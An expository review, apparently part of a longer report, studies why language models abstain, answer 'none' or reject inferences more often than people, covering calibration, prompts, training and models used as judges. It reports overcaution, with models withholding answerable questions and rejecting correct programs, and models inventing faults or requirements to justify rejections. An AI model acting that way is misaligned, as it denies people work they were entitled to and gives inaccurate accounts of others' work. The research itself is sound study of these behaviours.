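How well a threshold works depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. Kalai and colleagues cite a strict definition of calibration that Dawid proposed in 1982, using weather forecasts. It should rain on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other percentage.

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers sort the model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model orders 100 pairs of events. It is 90% confident about 60 of them and gets 48 right (80%). It is 60% confident about the other 40 and gets 26 right (65%). The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the weighted average is 8 points.

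A low calibration error doesn't make a model's confidence useful for deciding when to abstain. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated with no sensitivity. If a model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but nobody can use its confidence to pick out the mistakes.

A well-calibrated model can still be conservative. A model that is 70% confident about the order of many event pairs, and would be right about 70% of them, is already well calibrated on those pairs. If it answers only when its confidence is above 75%, it will leave them all undecided, and improving its calibration would not change that.

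Poor calibration does affect abstention, usually by making a model overconfident. If a model is 90% confident when it should be 70% confident, and its threshold for answering is 75%, it will answer when it should abstain. Training after the initial phase on web text can cause this overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and less so afterwards. *Represented but misread* (2026) also reports that models gave more extreme probabilities after such training.

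### Calibrated against whom?

When people disagree about the order of two events, it is unclear what a model's confidence should match. On COPA, an individual worker chose the majority's answer 77% of the time. Suppose the workers split 77 to 23 in favour of "before" on every pair, and a model was 77% confident in "before" each time.

Suppose a model matches human opinion exactly, giving the majority label a probability of 77% on every pair. If the correct answer is whatever a randomly chosen worker would say, the model is perfectly calibrated. If the correct answer is the majority label, the model's top choice is always right, so it is underconfident by 23 percentage points. If it abstained whenever its confidence was below 80%, it would leave every pair undecided. It could therefore appear far more cautious than people even though its probabilities match their answers.

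Nobody has checked whether this happened in Milan, which would require the individual votes. Some collections keep each annotator's answer, including UDS-T, a set of event pairs from 2019, so researchers can apply their own rule for settling disagreements. They could compare a model's confidence with the share of annotators who chose each relation.

### Reading a model's confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by ending a prompt with "Answer:" and reading off the probability of each permitted option as the next word. But if "none" is one of the options, a high probability for it is ambiguous, because the model may be unsure of the order or quite sure that the text leaves it open. It is therefore better to measure confidence first without an abstention option, as Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

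Kumaran and colleagues also showed models their own answers and asked them to rate their confidence on a ten-point scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did, but adding them to the probabilities improved predictions of when a model would abstain.

Repeated sampling can estimate a model's confidence even when the model returns only text. Eirew and colleagues asked a model five times for all the relations in a document, then counted the labels for each pair of events. If four answers were "before" and one was "vague", "before" got a confidence of 80% and "vague" got 20%. Five runs can only measure confidence in steps of 20 percentage points, but the researchers found that more runs did not improve accuracy.

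The researchers then used an optimisation program to find the consistent timeline that best fits the counts. Suppose all five runs put A before B and B before C, but three of the five put A after C. These answers conflict, and the order A, B, C agrees with 12 of the 15, more than any timeline that puts A after C. The program therefore puts A before C, even though most runs put it after. On the researchers' own news summaries, GPT-4o's score rose from 68.5 with a single run to 71.0 with a majority vote and 73.6 with the consistency step.

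Sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, which doesn't always indicate how likely they are to be wrong. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested a program that blocked answers based partly on how much three samples disagreed. When two sources in the prompt contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini tended to pick one source and stick to it. The program let through unsupported answers on 7 of 10 such questions.

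Hu, Huang and Feng (2024), in *Only One Relation Possible?*, define "vague" in terms of the other relations instead of treating it as one more label. Their program, METRE, scores each definite relation and compares the scores with a threshold that it calculates for each pair of events. If exactly one relation clears the threshold, METRE outputs that relation. It outputs "vague" if several do, because more than one relation is possible, or if none do, because its confidence in each is too low.

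In one example, a child has fallen asleep and the parent has some time to read. If the child wakes up before the parent stops reading, the label is sleep "before" reading. If the child sleeps throughout, the label is sleep "includes" reading. Both are possible, so the pair is vague, even though the sleep clearly started first.

Training METRE was awkward because the existing labels don't show which relations each "vague" covers. Hu and colleagues have the program guess them by taking its two highest-scoring relations, plus the one most easily confused with the top choice, such as "includes" for "before". On TimeBank-Dense, METRE scored 67.9, compared with 65.3 for a similar program that treated "vague" as an ordinary label. METRE also gave definite answers more often, and those answers were more accurate.

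In the Milan experiment, a model would have answered "None" whether it treated two orders as possible or no order as convincing. METRE labels both cases "vague".

### The answers that GPT-4o withheld

The third explanation is untested on the Milan pairs because De Santis and colleagues did not measure the models' confidence. They note that confidence is hard to estimate reliably for models whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. When the models checked their own inferences, the examples in the prompt implicitly set how strict to be.

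The best evidence for the explanation comes from Kumaran and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o, the larger version of one of the Milan models, 1,000 factual questions with four options each, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. When GPT-4o had to choose an answer, it got 63.7% right. When they added a fifth option for abstaining to the same questions, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%, although every question had a correct answer on the list.

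GPT-4o withheld 566 answers, and about 337 of them (60%) would have been right if its preferred answers had stayed the same. Its preferred option stayed the same on 82% of questions, so this figure is approximate. Withholding those answers makes sense only if a wrong answer is at least one and a half times as bad as a right answer is good. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimated that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

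This closely fits the third explanation, but the prompt encouraged it. The prompt stated that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Models also responded very differently to the same prompt. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions, so the researchers left it out of their analysis.

GPT-4o also applied its threshold loosely. Given one right answer and one wrong one, its confidence was higher for the right answer 90% of the time. If it had answered only the 434 questions it was most confident about, it should have got about 94% of them right, assuming that its confidence followed bell curves. It actually got 69% of its answers right. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or subject did, but a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by only about 12 points. Something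 else must have decided many of the cases, perhaps the false warning that some questions had no answer.

This affects how to interpret the Milan results, where the models did poorly on the COPA pairs they ordered, which seemed to be evidence against caution. GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions and was still wrong on almost a third of the rest. So a model can have a high threshold and still answer poorly if it applies that threshold loosely.

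A small, direct test would be to ask the models again about the pairs they left undecided, which seem to total about 18, without offering "none" as an option. Random guessing among the three remaining options would match people's answers on about six pairs. Eleven or more matches would happen by chance only about 1 time in 70, and would suggest that the models had abstained on pairs they could have answered.

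### What instructions do

Telling a model to abstain when unsure makes it abstain more, on answerable and unanswerable questions alike. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues measured this in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), using several sets of multiple-choice questions. One set has 900 questions about Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India. The researchers made half of them unanswerable by replacing the correct option with a wrong one. Every question offers "I don't know / none of the above", and some prompts add a warning about the consequences of a wrong answer.

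The rates for answerable questions and the sensitivities below follow from the published figures.

| Model | Warning | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable | Sensitivity (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | No | 33% | 8% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 51% | 17% | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | No | 27% | 12% | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Yes | 65% | 41% | 0.62 |

The warning changed how willing both models were to answer, and it changed Mixtral's willingness a great deal. Both models remained about as good as before at telling the two kinds of question apart.

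Mixtral's abstention rate on answerable questions rose by 29 percentage points, but its share of right answers fell by only 9, so most of the new abstentions replaced mistakes. A harsher warning raised GPT-4 Turbo's abstention rate on unanswerable questions further, to 62%, but Mixtral's was 54%, lower than with the milder warning.

Hintsanen's study includes GPT-4o mini, one of the two Milan models. Without any instruction to abstain, it gave unsupported answers to 38% of 50 questions. With the instruction, it gave none, but it also abstained on one of the ten answerable questions. GPT-4o did the same. An instruction can therefore make GPT-4o mini abstain needlessly, but ten questions are too few to estimate how often. The true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

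Other studies also find that the criterion moves while sensitivity stays fairly stable. *Represented but misread* compared prompts designed to bias a model's judgments. In the 14 comparisons where both quantities had room to change, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 and sensitivity in three. The paper concludes that a criterion is a property of a model and a prompt together. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same analysis to refusals of unsafe requests and finds that system prompts affect the criterion more than sensitivity.

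GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 2 may not have a single threshold for abstaining. They might have abstained much less often if prompted to give the most likely order.

Models seem to respond less well to the rewards and penalties that should set their threshold. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) uses prompts that state the points for right, wrong and refused answers. If refusing scores 0, a model that gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 8 for a wrong one should answer only when it is more than 89% confident. When a right answer gains 8 and a wrong one loses 1, the threshold falls to 11%, so even a blind guess among four options is worthwhile. But *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models of the time largely ignored penalties stated in prompts.

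Stating the threshold can work better than stating penalties, perhaps because the model doesn't have to work the threshold out. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain when their confidence was below a given level, which they varied from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more as the level rose, though Gemma 3 27B needed a different wording. With the original prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the level reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them it abstained on more than 80% of questions when the level was 100%.

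### What training does

Kalai and colleagues argue that training and testing push models towards guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". This is the case of *c* = 0, where abstaining never scores better than guessing. They compare models to students who bluff in exams. The difference, they argue, is that students later learn from life that bluffing has consequences, while developers keep judging models by test results.

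By this argument, models should abstain too little, which is the opposite of what happened in Milan. The two can be reconciled because "none", unlike "I don't know", can be the correct answer in a timing test. "Vague" is correct for nearly half of TimeBank-Dense, so choosing it often would help a model score well on a plain right-or-wrong test of that corpus. That depends on the scoring, since the measure that Eirew and colleagues use gives no credit for a correct "vague".

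Developers can also train a model to have a higher threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes a training method that gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty for a wrong answer. This applies the rule from the start of the section to training, so a penalty of 3 should teach a model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident. Different penalties did produce models suited to different levels of risk.

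Training can make a model abstain too often. Wen and colleagues' survey describes models that wrongly declined more questions after extra training, and *Honesty over Accuracy* leaves penalties for unnecessary abstention to future work. A model trained to be honest about its limits could well respond "none" to event-order questions it is able to answer. Nobody has shown that this happened to either Milan model.

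Two versions of the same model can have opposite biases. Dong and colleagues asked 44 models whether an action was sensible, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. They calculated the strength of the evidence by a fixed rule, so the scale was the same for every model. One release of Mistral-Small-24B said "yes" less often than the evidence warranted, and a later release of the same size said it too often. Of the 21 models whose threshold for saying "yes" they could measure well, 18 were conservative.

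Some of that apparent caution was a bias toward the word "no". When the researchers reworded the questions so that "no" meant going ahead, 12 of the 16 models they tested stayed conservative, but the answers of the other four turned out to reflect mainly this bias. A similar bias toward the word "none" could have raised the abstention rates in Milan, and De Santis and colleagues had no reworded version that would have revealed it.

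A threshold can also change with very little training. In *AbstentionOPSD* (November 2026), Li and Gu changed how often models abstained by training them on a single example. The example is a question about the price of a 36-minute payphone call. It gives the rate after the sixteenth minute, 20 cents a minute, but not the price of the first sixteen minutes. Their model, Qwen3-4B, often identified gaps like this while reasoning, then made up the missing figure and answered anyway.

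Li and Gu used a second copy of the model as a teacher. They prompted the teacher to answer if the question was answerable and to abstain if it wasn't, but gave the model being trained only the question. In each of ten training rounds, this model generated 32 attempts, and the method shifted its word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's. It never received a correct answer or a label marking the question as unanswerable.

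The researchers then tested the model on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science, some of them from AbstentionBench. Correct abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, while needless abstention on answerable ones rose from 0.0% to 3.2%. Adding the missing price to the training example removed the effect, leaving correct abstention at 45.8%.

The training made the model less likely to give unsupported answers, but no better at detecting missing information. Before training, it gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of the cases where its own reasoning had identified the gap, compared with 4.5% afterwards. To measure detection, Li and Gu trained a simple program to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's internal activity. The program scored 0.957 before the model's training and 0.955 after it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

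The experiment shows that a model's ability and its willingness to answer can vary separately, and that a developer could change that willingness unintentionally. It doesn't show why the Milan models abstained, because the models it tested started out too willing to answer. Other training examples produced needless abstention rates of up to 6.8%. Longer training also raised the rate, particularly on graduate-level science questions, where Li and Gu think the model mistakes its own lack of knowledge for a missing premise. A model could likewise treat an event order it can't work out as one the text leaves open.

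## Discarded inferences and the "no relation" label

De Santis and colleagues also call their models conservative because, before ordering any events, the models discarded many inferences that people would have kept. Models may be similarly conservative when they have to name the relation between two things and pick "no relation" from the list.

### Listing first, checking later

The model first lists the people, things and places in a text. It then writes the stated triplets and, without looking at them, the implied ones. The prompt for the implied triplets favours quantity and includes the line "avoiding false positives is not the main concern". Its suggested targets are people's intentions, feelings and qualities, and what probably happened before and after.

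The model then checks each implied triplet. It drops any that repeat something already on the list, and decides whether the text reasonably supports the rest. If it rejects one, it has to give a reason of at most 20 words.

In one example from the prompts, Alex immediately calls a school to complain to the principal. The model infers that Alex expects the principal to solve the problem. This inference fails the check because talking to the principal doesn't show that Alex expects a solution. The model then revises the inference to say that Alex expects the principal to listen, and the new version goes through the same check. The model stops revising after three rejections, and it can stop sooner if it finds no way to fix the triplet.

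The model never rechecks rejected inferences, so a wrongly rejected one can come back only in an altered form. But the check did catch mistakes. On SocialIQA, 8.0% of Mistral Large 2's triplets were hallucinated before the check and none were afterwards.

### What the models threw away

People labelled the same triplets as factual, deducible or wrong, and discarding a triplet counted as the model labelling it wrong. On SocialIQA, Mistral rejected 22.5% of the triplets and people rejected 7.0%. Mistral rejected 18.3% of all the triplets when most people thought they were deducible. De Santis and colleagues call this over-pruning. GPT-4o mini was also significantly stricter than people, who rejected 1.5% of its triplets.

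On COPA, Mistral rejected 14.8% and people 10.9%, a difference that was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.065). People rejected 14.9% of GPT-4o mini's triplets, and the model showed no sign of being stricter than they were. The researchers think people became stricter because COPA's short, factual sentences give less support for guesses about feelings and motives. The COPA readers were also paid workers instead of students.

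Similar totals can hide a lot of disagreement, however. Mistral's percentages fit 71 triplets on SocialIQA and 203 on COPA, which gives these counts:

| Mistral Large 2's triplets | SocialIQA | COPA |
|---|---|---|
| Model rejected, people called deducible | 13 | 24 |
| Model kept, people rejected | 2 | 16 |
| Both rejected | 3 | 6 |
| Both kept | 53 | 157 |

People overruled about 80% of Mistral's rejections on both SocialIQA (13 of 16) and COPA (24 of 30), so the model was still discarding inferences that people accept. The totals were closer on COPA because Mistral also kept many triplets that people rejected. When people reviewed the final lists, they flagged 14.1% of Mistral's COPA triplets for removal, compared with 3.3% on SocialIQA.

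The SocialIQA result looks like excessive strictness. If the model and people were equally strict, a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 2 would happen about 1 time in 135, while a split like COPA's 24 to 16 would happen more than a quarter of the time. The problem on COPA was that Mistral and people mostly rejected different inferences. They agreed on six rejections, when chance alone would have produced about three.

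Two details of the method could have inflated Mistral's rejection rate on SocialIQA. First, Mistral produced nine triplets for a typical text, so the 15 texts should have yielded far more than 71. The forms probably showed only some of them, and if the researchers favoured rejected triplets, 22.5% is too high, though the share that people overruled would be unaffected. Second, the researchers don't say whether rejections include triplets dropped as duplicates. People would call a duplicate deducible, since it repeats something the model had already accepted.

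Majority voting may explain much of the timing gap, but it seems to matter less here. Individual students probably rejected about 9% of the real SocialIQA triplets on average, well below Mistral's rate. Their overall average of 24.8% is similar to Mistral's, but it probably includes the five fabricated triplets on every form. Students disagreed with the majority 16.8% of the time, and the majority rejected about 4% of the real triplets, so individuals could have rejected at most about 21% of the real ones.

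### People often backed the rejections

Another part of the form showed people a triplet that the model had discarded and asked whether they agreed with the decision. On SocialIQA, they agreed with 9 of 12 discards by Mistral and 5 of 10 by GPT-4o mini. On COPA, they agreed with 12 of 12 by Mistral and 8 of 9 by GPT-4o mini.

This is hard to reconcile with the labels. On COPA, people labelled 24 of Mistral's 30 rejected triplets deducible, yet they agreed with all 12 rejections they reviewed. If those 12 came from the same 30, a majority had labelled at least six of them deducible.

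The answer options may be partly responsible. People could fully agree, somewhat agree or disagree with a discard, which counted as supported if more people fully agreed than disagreed. Anyone with mild doubts could choose "somewhat agree", which counted for neither side. People may also have found a discard reasonable once they saw that the model had made it, even if they would have kept the triplet themselves.

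People's standards for such inferences are easy to move. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against possible answers to 100 questions, 50 from SocialIQA and 50 from another collection. The arguments added no evidence. One said that a bedroom is a poor place to listen to the radio in private because many people share theirs. Five people then rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

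On SocialIQA, people who saw an argument against an answer rated it 0.94 points lower on average than other people who saw no argument. For correct answers, the drop was 1.39 points. Even an argument *in favour* lowered the ratings of correct answers slightly, by 0.26 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious.

On the Milan forms, people rated the model's reason only if they had agreed with the discard, so they may not have read the reason before deciding. The reasons therefore can't fully explain why people agreed with the discards. But if one paragraph can move a rating by almost a point, changing the question could plausibly lead people to call an inference "rightly discarded" when they would otherwise have labelled it "deducible". The over-pruning figures depend on which question one takes as measuring people's real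 opinion. The labels seem the better measure because they don't start from the model's verdict.

People could also add triplets they thought were missing. They typically added between 6 and 16, depending on the model and collection, but few of these matched anything the model had discarded. The overlap was 9.6% for Mistral and 12.5% for GPT-4o mini on SocialIQA, and 1.6% and 5.9% on COPA. Most of the additions had never been on the model's list, so a more lenient check would have recovered few of them. This was especially true of additions about what had to be true beforehand, what would follow, and what the people in the text were like.

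The low overlap doesn't show that it was right to discard the inferences, though. Someone may accept an inference when asked about it and still not think it worth adding.

### What the prompt asked for

The checking prompt tells the model to judge each triplet "without being excessively strict". It adds that a good inference need not be stated in the text and may not even need a premise there. But two of the prompt's four worked examples are rejections.

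One is Alex's complaint. In the other, Leah and Fawn have been classmates for five years, and the inference that they are friends is rejected. That is defensible, since classmates can dislike each other, but many readers would guess that two people mentioned together like this get along. The example teaches the model that a likely inference isn't always good enough to accept.

The accepted examples don't make the standard much clearer. One is the inference that Jesse takes care of the dog she walks, which is nearly certain. The other is that Quinn, who pours her heart out to her partner, wants to be understood. That is a guess about someone's state of mind, as is the rejected inference that Alex wants the complaint solved, and it is hard to say why they should be treated differently. A model would have to work out the standard from four examples that are not fully consistent.

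The rejection rate therefore partly reflects which examples the researchers chose. They don't report testing other versions of the prompt or giving people the same examples.

The prompt also requires a reason for a rejection but not for an acceptance. Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that requests like this can make a model much stricter. They asked five models whether short programs met their written requirements, using more than 700 tasks that each came with a correct program and a faulty one. Rejecting a correct program was therefore a mistake, whatever a human reviewer might have thought.

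When asked a plain yes-or-no question, the models rejected between 25% and 75% of the correct programs, depending on the model and the set of tasks. On one set, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs. That rose to 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and to 73.2% when it had to explain and fix any fault it found. Asking for explanations also reduced the share of faulty programs it accepted, but only from 2.4% to zero.

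In almost half of the 4,190 mistaken rejections that Jin and Chen classified, a model reported a logical error that the program didn't have. In another 14%, it said the program broke a requirement that wasn't in the task. A model asked to justify a "no" can apparently invent a reason.

The effect varies between models. Mistral Small 3.1 rejected fewer correct programs in the same set when asked to explain its answers (31.1% instead of 35.9%), but more when also asked for a fix (48.8%). In Milan the request for a correction came in a separate prompt, so it may not have influenced the model's judgment. The design of the check is still a reason to expect too many rejections, and running it once with plain yes-or-no answers would show how many the wording caused.

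### What a text entails

A text strictly entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. Readers also accept natural conclusions that don't meet this standard. If Quinn pours her heart out, they conclude that she wants to be understood, though she might have another reason.

De Santis and colleagues compared the two standards using DeBERTa, a language model trained to sort pairs of sentences into entailment, contradiction and neutral. They turned each triplet into a short sentence and tested whether the original text entailed it. Of the triplets that people called factual, DeBERTa classified 85% to 97% as entailed, depending on the model and collection. For deducible triplets, the figure ranged from 17% to 72%, so much of what readers reasonably infer would fail a strict entailment test.

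Only 37% of the COPA inferences that Mistral kept as deducible counted as entailed, so it evidently accepted many conclusions that go beyond entailment. None of the triplets it discarded counted as entailed, but people thought most of them deducible. Mistral evidently accepted fewer conclusions beyond entailment than people did, or different ones.

The models did read literally when deciding what a text states. People called a triplet factual even if the text said it in other words, while the models usually called it deducible unless the wording was nearly the same. People labeled 9.9% of Mistral's SocialIQA triplets factual when the model had labeled them deducible. This affected the check, because only deducible triplets had to go through it.

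DeBERTa is unreliable for settling disagreements between people and a model. It treated an accusation of theft as proof of theft, and a man's having "anticipated cold weather on his trip" as proof that he experienced it. It labeled the meaningless sentence "Bar is at" as entailed. Given a text in which Jesse helped a friend "even though" she had homework, it labeled the claim that she had homework as a contradiction.

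The SocialIQA figures in this comparison also conflict with the main results. Of the GPT-4o mini triplets that people rejected, DeBERTa reportedly classified 85.7% as entailed, which requires at least seven such triplets. The main results imply that there was only one, or perhaps two. The comparison must have used different labels from the main results, so the COPA results are safer to rely on.

### When no label fits

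Aguda, Wilson and colleagues (2025) studied relation extraction in *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models*. In this task, a model reads a sentence with two marked names and chooses the relation between them, such as employer and employee, from a fixed list that includes NO_RELATION.

In one example from Aguda and colleagues, the model reasons that OWNER_OF or SHAREHOLDER_OF would describe the relation best. Neither is on the list of allowed labels, so it chooses NO_RELATION. They call this a Hobson's choice, meaning a choice between taking what is offered and taking nothing. They use the term "conservative bias" for cases where the model's reasoning includes a better relation but its answer is the safe label.

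The sentences came from REFinD, a collection built from companies' financial reports, and TACRED, which draws on news and web text. The researchers tried three prompts, each telling the model to think step by step. The constrained prompt required an answer from the list, the semi-constrained prompt let the model suggest its own relation, and the open-ended prompt gave no list. They ran each prompt at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.5; a higher temperature makes the output more random.

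These are the results for the constrained prompt, with the lower temperature first:

| Model | Collection | Conservative bias | Invented a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | REFinD | 1.1%, 1.3% | 0.04%, 0.06% |
| GPT-4 | TACRED | 8.0%, 7.1% | 15.5%, 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | REFinD | 0.3%, 1.1% | 8.2%, 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TACRED | 10.8%, 4.0% | 9.6%, 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B | REFinD | 2.5%, 19.2% | 3.8%, 3.0% |
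| Mistral 7B | TACRED | 13.0%, 15.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |

Aguda and colleagues conclude that conservative bias is twice as common as hallucination, by which they mean inventing a label, but the table doesn't support this. Conservative bias averaged 7.0% and hallucination 6.5%, and conservative bias was the more common of the two in 7 of the 12 settings. On REFinD, GPT-4 showed conservative bias more than 20 times as often as it invented labels, but on TACRED it did so only about half as often.

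Both columns are probably shares of all items, and the table above treats them that way, but this isn't certain. The published formulas define invented labels as a share of all cases and conservative bias as a share of only the cases where the model fell back on NO_RELATION. If that were right, conservative bias would be more common than invented labels in only 3 of the 12 settings once both were converted to the same base. But the formulas can't be right as printed, because they imply that in one setting Llama chose NO_RELATION for 100% of the TACRED items while inventing labels for 2.6% of them.

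According to the answer key, choosing NO_RELATION was never a mistake in this study. The researchers used only items that annotators had already labelled "no relation", about 13,000 from REFinD and 84,000 from TACRED. They left out the items for which a listed relation was correct, and only those could have shown a model abstaining too much.

The "no relation" label loses information because it covers both unrelated pairs and pairs whose relation isn't on the list, as its name in REFinD, "NO/OTHER RELATION", shows. With the open-ended prompt, GPT-4 named a relation for 77% to 82% of the pairs that annotators had labelled "no relation". Splitting the label into "unrelated" and "related in some other way" would remove most of the cases where "no relation" is the only label available for a related pair.

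The semi-constrained prompt offers better evidence of reluctance because it let the model answer with a better relation than those listed. On REFinD, which uses financial reports, GPT-4 suggested a new relation for only 7% to 10% of pairs. Its conservative-bias rate was 38% to 41%, which means that it often came up with a better relation and was allowed to give it, but still chose from the list. With the same instructions on TACRED, which uses news, GPT-4 suggested a new relation for 27% to 28% of pairs and had a conservative-bias rate of 9% to 10%.

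Aguda and colleagues attribute the bias to training meant to reduce hallucination, but they didn't test this. They also describe a trade-off where models that invent less hold back more. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from only three models, and on REFinD, GPT-4 both invented fewer labels and held back less than Mistral 7B.

The finding has limited bearing on event order. "Before", "after" and "while" cover almost every way two real events can be related in time, so a model that identifies the order can nearly always find a label for it. If the Milan models chose "none", it was more likely because they were uncertain of the order than because the list lacked the right word.

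### Models as filters and judges

Developers now often use one model to check another's output, a job people used to do. Several studies from 2026 compare model and human checkers, and some find the models stricter.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a model that graded answers to legal questions against official ones. Two of the study's authors graded the same answers. For 10.8% of all the answers, the model rejected what the authors had accepted, and for 0.9% it accepted what they had rejected. It tended to reject answers that were consistent with the official one but less specific. This is quite close to over-pruning, since the model rejected answers for leaving out details when a person could see that they were good enough.

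*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.2, which checked whether sources supported the claims in AI-generated search answers. Of the 102 claims that a human annotator labelled, the model flagged 12 that the annotator considered supported. The study attributes these disagreements to the model applying its criterion for overstatement to borderline claims that the annotator accepted. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), every model flagged content more readily than the median human rater, though models from the same company could differ widely.

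Other studies find that models are not consistently stricter or more lenient than people. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 essays. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and changing a model's version shifted its severity by up to 133 points. In one comparison, the models' severity varied at least eight times as much as that of trained human raters. Whether a model is stricter than people therefore depends largely on which model is used.

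Recent models still differ in this way. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models and three people scored legal reasoning about human rights cases. Claude Opus 4.7 was the strictest model and gave lower scores than the people did, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most lenient about conciseness. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared model and human ratings of research papers. For papers that had been rejected or accepted as posters, ratings from OpenAI and Anthropic models did not differ significantly from human ratings, while those from Google's Gemini were higher.

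A model used as a filter can also let too much through. Some grammar tests use pairs of sentences, one correct and one made wrong by a slight change, and people sometimes reject the official answer because both sentences sound fine to them. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines what happens when a model replaces the people who check these pairs. Earlier work had found that models match the intended answers better than people do, so a model will pass pairs that people would have thrown out.

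These studies don't support a general rule that models reject more than people do. The stricter models seem to reject things that are vague, incomplete or slightly overstated, which people tend to accept. That fits the discards on SocialIQA, where the model had to judge guesses about feelings and motives that no short text could fully support.

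## Caution and overcommitment in other tasks

If general caution explained the Milan result, language models should also hold back more than people in tasks unrelated to time. They do in some tasks, but in others they commit more readily than people or answer questions that have no answer. In one early study, the same chatbot showed all three behaviors.

### Did Sharon cut her foot?

Psychologists distinguish bridging inferences, which connect two statements, from elaborative inferences, which add something plausible that the rest of the text doesn't need. *Retrieving text inferences* (Singer and Remillard, 2004) gives the example of Valerie, who leaves early for a birthday party. If the next sentence says that she spent an hour shopping at the mall, readers infer that she was buying a present, because that explains the shopping. Without that sentence, readers could still reasonably think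 she is bringing a present, but nothing else in the text depends on it.

*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether chatbots treat bridging and elaborative inferences differently. In one of its 24 passages, Sharon is swimming near some rocks and steps on a piece of glass. In the bridging version, she then calls desperately for help. In the elaborative version, she had been looking for a lost watch. A third version states explicitly that she cut her foot. The question for all three versions is "Did she cut her foot?"

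Each passage was run 1,000 times on an early 2023 version of ChatGPT and on Vicuna, a smaller model trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT.

| What the passage contained | ChatGPT said yes | Vicuna said yes |
|---|---|---|
| The fact itself | 95% | 79% |
| Grounds for a bridging inference | 51% | 25% |
| Grounds for an elaborative inference | 26% | 20% |

ChatGPT accepted only about half of the bridging inferences, which looks cautious. Vicuna accepted even fewer, but it also denied a fifth of the facts stated in the passages, so poor reading may explain its low acceptance rate better than caution does.

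It is less clear that people would have accepted more inferences. Cai and colleagues took their human averages from an earlier experiment and warn that some materials had changed since. Singer and Remillard report that on many measures, such as how long people take to answer questions about them, bridging inferences are hardly distinguishable from stated facts. That suggests people accept them readily, though response speed doesn't directly measure willingness to say yes. In Singer and Remillard's own experiments, people also recollected stated ideas better than implied ones. Cai and colleagues' main finding was that ChatGPT, like people, made bridging inferences more often than elaborative ones.

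Other tests in the same study suggest that this caution is not general. One used garbled sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter." This literally means that the candle received the daughter, but a reader can assume that "to" is missing and conclude that the daughter received the candle. ChatGPT interpreted 74% of such sentences nonliterally, compared with 45% for people in an earlier experiment. Vicuna did so for 50%, which was not reliably different from people.

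Another test used trivia questions that contained a mistake. One asked for the comic strip in which Snoopy is a black and white cat, although Snoopy is a dog. The instructions told the models to answer "wrong" if they found an error, and gave an example. ChatGPT answered "wrong" to 13% of the questions when the incorrect word was close in meaning to the right one, and to 17% when it was further off, such as "mouse" for "dog". Vicuna did so for about 2% in both cases. Cai and colleagues note that both models caught far fewer of these errors than people do.

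ChatGPT often declined to conclude that a woman who stepped on glass and called for help had cut her foot, yet it usually didn't object when Snoopy was described as a cat. A single high threshold for accepting claims would not produce both results. But ChatGPT may not have noticed the error about Snoopy, in which case it would not have applied a threshold at all.

ChatGPT also usually chose one reading when a sentence had two. In "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle", either man could have had the rifle. Across such sentences, ChatGPT answered yes about 97% of the time to questions like whether the hunter used a rifle, and about 9% of the time to questions like whether the poacher had one. The instructions allowed only yes or no, so it could not say that a sentence was unclear without breaking them. Vicuna answered yes to the same two kinds of question 97% and 72% of the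 time, so a general preference for the word "no" cannot explain why Vicuna so rarely accepted inferences like Sharon's cut foot.

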